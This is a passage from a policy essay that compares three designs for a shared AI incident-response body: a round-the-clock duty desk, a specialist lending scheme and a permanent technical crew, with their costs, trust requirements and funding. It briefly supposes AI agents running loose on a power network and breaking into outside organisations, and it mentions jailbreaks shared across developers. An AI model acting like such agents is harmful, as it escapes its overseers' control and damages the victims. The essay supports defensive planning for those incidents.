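Mengesha replies that a partial arrangement still helps its members, and that separate groups can connect later if their procedures are compatible. This is right for an emergency desk, since a Chinese desk and an American one could exchange calls without sharing members, funds or secrets, as long as they agreed on a few terms and each kept someone on duty.

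Capture by the largest members is a greater danger for a body that sets standards than for one that responds to incidents. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies stay ahead by letting them write everyone else's rules. Some people in the industry have the same worry about SAFA, especially on behalf of open-source developers. This is a good reason to keep incident response out of SAFA, or at least under separate management.

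A response body could still favour its main funders by helping them first or by delaying a warning that would embarrass them. To make this less likely, the body should publish the order in which it answers simultaneous calls, and no member should be able to block a warning to a victim. Developers may resist the second rule, but without it victims would have little reason to trust the body.

### Whether governments already do this

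Another organisation that mainly circulates reports would add little, because there are already channels for sharing them. IT-ISAC, a centre where technology companies share information about threats, responded to the 2025 plan by suggesting that existing centres of its kind be used for AI threats too (*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*). The suggestion is sensible, although IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome. CISA already had a voluntary process for sharing information about AI security incidents, which sets out what the agency does with that information (CISA, 2025). According to The Vanguard USA, the October 2026 practices also call for developers to share control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA.

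But these agencies have overlapping roles, and it is unclear which would lead. A report in August proposed naming AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). The White House then left CISA out of its AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that Senator Edward Markey has proposed another body, a five-member federal board that would investigate major incidents but have no regulatory powers.

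An engineer dealing with an active agent on a power company's network should not have to work out which of these offices to ring. A shared desk, with people on duty who know whom to contact, could make the calls for her. An existing centre or agency could run the desk, so companies would not need to create a new organisation.

### Three designs

A shared body could take three main forms. A duty desk would answer calls at any hour, keep an up-to-date list of contacts and connect the organisations involved. A lending scheme would keep a register of vetted specialists with other jobs and arrange for them to help. A permanent technical crew would have its own investigators and equipment.

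| | Duty desk | Lending scheme | Permanent crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes | Probably a day or more | Hours, if the client has arranged access |
| Standing cost | About 5 full-time jobs | About half a job for exercises, plus a coordinator | About 16 full-time jobs |
| Trust needed | Low: contacts and basic facts | High: visitors see logs and internal methods | Highest: clients agree access before an incident |
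| Authority | To call and warn, not to give orders | The borrower directs the work | Only what a contract or law grants |

These staffing estimates are rough. Keeping one person at the desk around the clock takes less than one full-time job from each of six developers. If each developer nominates five people for the lending scheme, and each person spends four days a year on joint exercises, the exercises take 120 days in total, a little over half of one person's working year. That excludes any time people spend on loan.

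The crew's cost is based on two teams of eight. If there were 24 five-day incidents a year, as in the earlier pooling calculation, each team would be working on an incident only about 16% of the time. The teams could spend the rest on exercises, research and help for smaller organisations, but members would have to value that work enough to keep paying for it.

The desk is most valuable when the same flaw affects every developer at once, because it can warn six companies almost as easily as one. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak that works at one developer and may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company finishes its own review. Such an emergency would overwhelm the other two designs, since two crews can serve only two clients and companies will keep their specialists for their own use, as electricity companies did before Hurricane Sandy.

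### Which tasks suit each design

The desk suits tasks that depend on reaching the right person quickly, such as warning a victim, asking who owns an agent, or telling other developers about a flaw they may share. Each company would give the desk a phone number that someone answers at all hours and name a role with the power to pause work, such as the on-call incident commander. If nobody answered within, say, 15 minutes, the desk would call a named executive. The desk would never order a pause itself. The contact list should also include cloud providers and government duty officers, and staff should test it with surprise calls.

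The desk also needs a common way to describe how serious an incident is. Mengesha notes that nuclear agencies have a standard scale for this, so people in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI developers could agree on something simpler. At a minimum, the desk should be able to say whether an agent is still active, whether it has reached an outside organisation and whether anyone is in physical danger.

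A lending scheme is better for questions that take days and need unusual knowledge. A developer might borrow a hospital engineer to judge what an agent could have damaged, or an independent alignment researcher for a second opinion before a restart. The scheme should settle confidentiality, pay and liability when specialists join, because negotiating those terms during an incident can easily take longer than the specialist's work. Rival developers could lend people more comfortably to a victim of an incident than to one another.

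A permanent crew would be most useful to the organisations that agents break into. Many of them have small security teams, and they can let the crew in without exposing anyone's model. The crew could search machines, preserve logs before they expire, and trace one agent across several victims. It could also keep a tested AI model on its own hardware to read attack logs for victims whose usual model refused to.

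The shared response body should not be responsible for stopping a developer's training run, because it would arrive too late and the developer's own engineers know the system better.

Funding a shared crew is harder than finding work for it. The law gives oil companies a reason to keep funding their spill crews, but AI developers have no comparable duty to help the victims of their agents. A regulator could create that duty by requiring each large developer to show who would provide the help, and could let developers meet the requirement by joining a shared crew.

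Until then, a desk could collect evidence on whether a crew is needed. If it logged several victims a year who had asked for technical help and found none, governments and developers would know roughly how large a crew to pay for. If most callers only needed to reach the right person, the desk would be enough.
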